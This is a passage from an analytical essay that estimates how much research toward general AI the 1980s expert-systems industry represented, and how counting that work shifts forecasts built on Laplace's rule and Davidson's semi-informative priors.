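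More recent evidence shows that such losses can have lasting effects. Gofman and Jin (2021) counted 211 AI professors who left American universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018, of whom 149 took jobs in industry and 62 started companies. Universities that lost more tenured AI professors later produced fewer AI entrepreneurs, though the study did not measure the effect on discoveries. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 paper's model, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. If something similar happened in the 1980s, a count of the people who left would understate the loss.

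An example gives a sense of scale. Suppose 200 researchers moved to companies for five years each, and the share of their time that they spent on research fell from one half to one fifth. The loss would be

200 × 5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 300 person-years of research.

The loss of university researchers matters for judging whether the boom helped or hurt the field. But a forecaster who counts university researchers year by year shouldn't also subtract the 300 years from the industry's total, because that would count the loss twice. A professor who left in 1983 is already missing from the university count for 1984.

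### Calculating research-equivalent years

The calculation starts with the industry's person-years and applies three discounts:

research-equivalent years = person-years × technical share × research share × relevance to general AI.

The technical share is the part of the work that isn't sales, administration or factory work. The research share is the part of the technical work aimed at finding new methods. Relevance is the part of that research that bears on general AI.

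At the four software vendors with good staff records, about 57 percent of employees had technical or support jobs. The share was probably lower at Symbolics, which had a factory, and higher among in-house groups, which had no sales force. The central estimate is 60 percent, with a range of 50 to 70 percent.

The research share is harder to estimate. In 1986 the main vendors had about 1,250 technical employees, which is 57 percent of the midpoint of their estimated headcount. They probably had about 23 papers at that year's AAAI conference. If each paper represents six person-years of research, including co-authors' work, failed ideas and results published elsewhere or not at all, the total is 138 person-years, or 11 percent of the technical staff's time. The number of person-years per paper is a guess. With 10 papers and four person-years each, the share is 3 percent, and with 40 papers and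 eight person-years each, it is 26 percent. The vendors' share is probably too high for in-house groups like Sperry's, which mainly applied existing tools, and too low for companies with research laboratories.

The three best-known technical results give a rough estimate of the share of work relevant to general AI. De Kleer's truth-maintenance system and IntelliCorp's frames both dealt with general problems of reasoning, though mostly for narrow uses, so each might count as half. Moon's garbage collector was useful to all kinds of programmers, so it counts as zero. The average is one third. Including Cyc would raise it, but the 50,000 person-years exclude the consortium where Cyc began. Three famous results are not a representative sample, so the range is wide, from 10 percent for a forecaster who mostly agrees with McCarthy or Sutton to 70 percent for one who leans toward Lenat and Feigenbaum.

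| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-years, 1980–1993 | 27,000 | 50,000 | 92,000 |
| Technical share | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Research share | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Relevance to general AI | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Research-equivalent years, rounded** | **40** | **900** | **11,000** |

The central calculation is

50,000 × 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.3 = 900.

The four numbers are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the range narrows to about 160 to 3,600. This calculation combines the errors in the same way as for the person-year total, but uses logarithms because the four numbers are multiplied together.

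Changing one number at a time shows which matters most:

| Number changed from low to high | Research-equivalent years |
|---|---|
| Research share | 270–2,250 |
| Relevance to general AI | 300–2,100 |
| Person-years | 490–1,660 |
| Technical share | 750–1,050 |

A sample of staff diaries or project reports would therefore help a forecaster more than better payroll records. A few dozen reports could show how often knowledge engineers ran into problems that existing methods couldn't solve.

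A forecaster who fully accepts the argument for counting most of the work would treat all technical work as research and all of it as relevant to general AI. The central total would then be 30,000 research-equivalent years, more than 30 times the estimate of 900. Almost all of that difference comes from whether encoding knowledge counts as research.

### Research talent at consultancies today

Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked at a similar question for consultancies in machine learning, the approach behind most of today's AI. In *How much technical talent is there*, they identified 403 of these companies, with about 3,269,000 employees in all. They scored employees' LinkedIn résumés with keyword filters and language models, and estimated that 1,121 people (80 percent interval: 252 to 3,165) had the skills for technical machine-learning research.

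The central estimate is about 0.03 percent of the 3.3 million employees, but most of them worked for giant firms that also did many other things. The share was 1.7 percent in firms with 100 to 999 employees and 2.6 percent in firms with fewer than 100, and it reached 20 percent in some individual firms. An average for all consultancies would therefore be misleading, as would one that combined Teknowledge with the whole payroll of Texas Instruments.

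Most expert-systems vendors had fewer than 1,000 employees, so the smaller consultancies are the better comparison. The central estimate for the 1980s implies that research took up 6 percent of staff time (0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06). Using 2 percent instead would give 1,000 person-years of research and, with the same relevance, 300 research-equivalent years. Vendors in the 1980s may well have spent a higher share of staff time on research, because so many started in university laboratories.

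The consultancy figures are uncertain too. In a test set, the method wrongly classified 7.4 percent of the people without research skills as having them. Among 3.3 million people, that error rate would produce about 240,000 false positives. Schons and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that such skills are rare at consultancies, so their result depends heavily on that assumption. When they applied the same method to the AI company Anthropic, they found only 9 researchers among 2,000 employees, which they recognized was implausibly low.

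They also measured what people could do rather than how they spent their time. Eight organizations completed a three-day research task, and three scored above 90 percent. But even very capable consultancies preferred a client to choose the research direction. The same was probably true of many knowledge engineers in the 1980s, some of whom could have done research if a customer had asked.

### The effect on a forecast

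The simplest way to turn past effort into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It treats each researcher-year as a trial that could have produced general AI. After *E* failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (*E* + 1) ÷ (*E* + 2). Multiplying the chances for the next *M* trials cancels nearly everything and leaves (*E* + 1) ÷ (*E* + *M* + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

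*M* ÷ (*E* + *M* + 1), or almost exactly *M* ÷ (*E* + *M*).

The table shows the result first with *E* and *M* both at 100,000 researcher-years, then with both at one million. These are round numbers for illustration. Adding 30,000 years counts all the industry's technical work in full, and adding 3,000 counts the same work at one-tenth weight.

| Past years added for the industry | *E* and *M* at 100,000 | *E* and *M* at 1,000,000 |
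|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 900 | 49.8% | 49.98% |
| 3,000 | 49.3% | 49.9% |
| 30,000 | 43.5% | 49.3% |
| 50,000 | 40.0% | 48.8% |

The boom moves the forecast by more than a percentage point only if the rest of the field's past effort was fairly small and the industry's work is given nearly full weight as research toward general AI.

Treating the past and the future differently can cause a much larger error. The CSET study by Rathinam and Kinoshita put the number of AI developers in the United States at about 519,000 in March 2026. A forecaster who counted 100,000 past researcher-years, and counted one year of all those developers' work as future research, would get an 84 percent chance of success in that year. The central estimates of research share and relevance from the 1980s combine to 3 percent. Applying that only to the future work would cut the 519,000 to about 15,600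 and the chance to 13 percent. Applying it to the past years as well would bring the chance back to 84 percent, because the two discounts cancel. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research in 2026, so the amount of work in a researcher-year is no longer stable.

Excluding past work on failed approaches has a similar effect. If half of the 100,000 past years went into methods that later failed, excluding those years would raise the chance from 50 percent to 67 percent, even though nobody had learned anything new about how to build general AI.

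#### Adjusting for quality

Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick looked at the size of the field for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They argued that forecasters should count quality-adjusted researcher-years, funding and computing power instead of calendar years. Like a research-equivalent year, a quality-adjusted year gives more weight to better research, but it doesn't necessarily depend on whether the research aims at general AI.

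They didn't produce a quality-adjusted total. By most of their measures, AI made up about 10 percent of computer science research, but they acknowledged that the measures mainly captured quantity. AI research had also won roughly 10 percent of the major prizes in computer science, which they took as a sign that its quality was about average. This share is weak evidence about the expert-systems industry, since prize committees reward the best work in a field and most of the industry's staff published nothing.

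Their publication data show that later research soon outweighed the boom, which looked enormous at the time. The number of AI papers at least doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, then grew by about 50 percent every five years until 2010. If the number exactly doubled every five years until 1995 and grew steadily within each period, the whole field's papers from 1980 to 1993 made up only about a seventh of all those published by 2010.

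#### Counting percentage growth

Tom Davidson wrote *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The report starts from Laplace's rule. After 64 years of AI research since 1956, the rule gives a 20 percent chance of general AI in the next 16 years, by 2036. Davidson thought this was too high because the rule assumes a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of research.

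He therefore let the forecaster choose the first chance. If it is 1 in *X*, the simplest version of his formula is

*M* ÷ (*E* + *M* + *X* − 1).

With *X* at 300, the chance by 2036 falls to 4.2 percent, his central estimate when he counted calendar years. A low starting chance also makes past effort matter less. Suppose a forecaster gives the first researcher-year a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. With *E* and *M* at 100,000, the result is 33 percent, and adding all 30,000 years of the industry's technical work lowers it by only 3 percentage points.

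Davidson preferred to define a trial as a 1 percent increase in total researcher-years so far, rather than as a single researcher-year. Another 1,000 researcher-years therefore count as one trial when the total is 100,000, but only a tenth of one when it is a million. The idea is that each 1 percent increase brings about the same amount of progress. Because AI research was growing faster than most fields, this definition raised his central estimate for 2036 from about 4 percent to 8 percent.

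He wanted to measure growth in the number of researchers, adjusted for quality, but none of his sources reported that. The growth rates he found ranged from 3 to 21 percent a year, and he relied mainly on the number of peer-reviewed papers, which had grown by about 11 percent a year over two decades. The same measure would have excluded most of the 1980s expert-systems industry, because employees such as salespeople at Symbolics and knowledge engineers at American Express rarely published papers.

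The boom can still affect Davidson's method if the forecaster expects a fixed amount of future work. Going from 100,000 researcher-years to 200,000 takes about 70 increases of 1 percent, each of which counts as a trial. Adding the same 100,000 years to a starting total of 130,000 takes only 57, so counting the industry's 30,000 years would remove almost a fifth of the future trials. Davidson instead assumed that the total would keep growing by the same percentage each year. At 11 percent a year, there are between 10 and 11 trials a year from either starting total.
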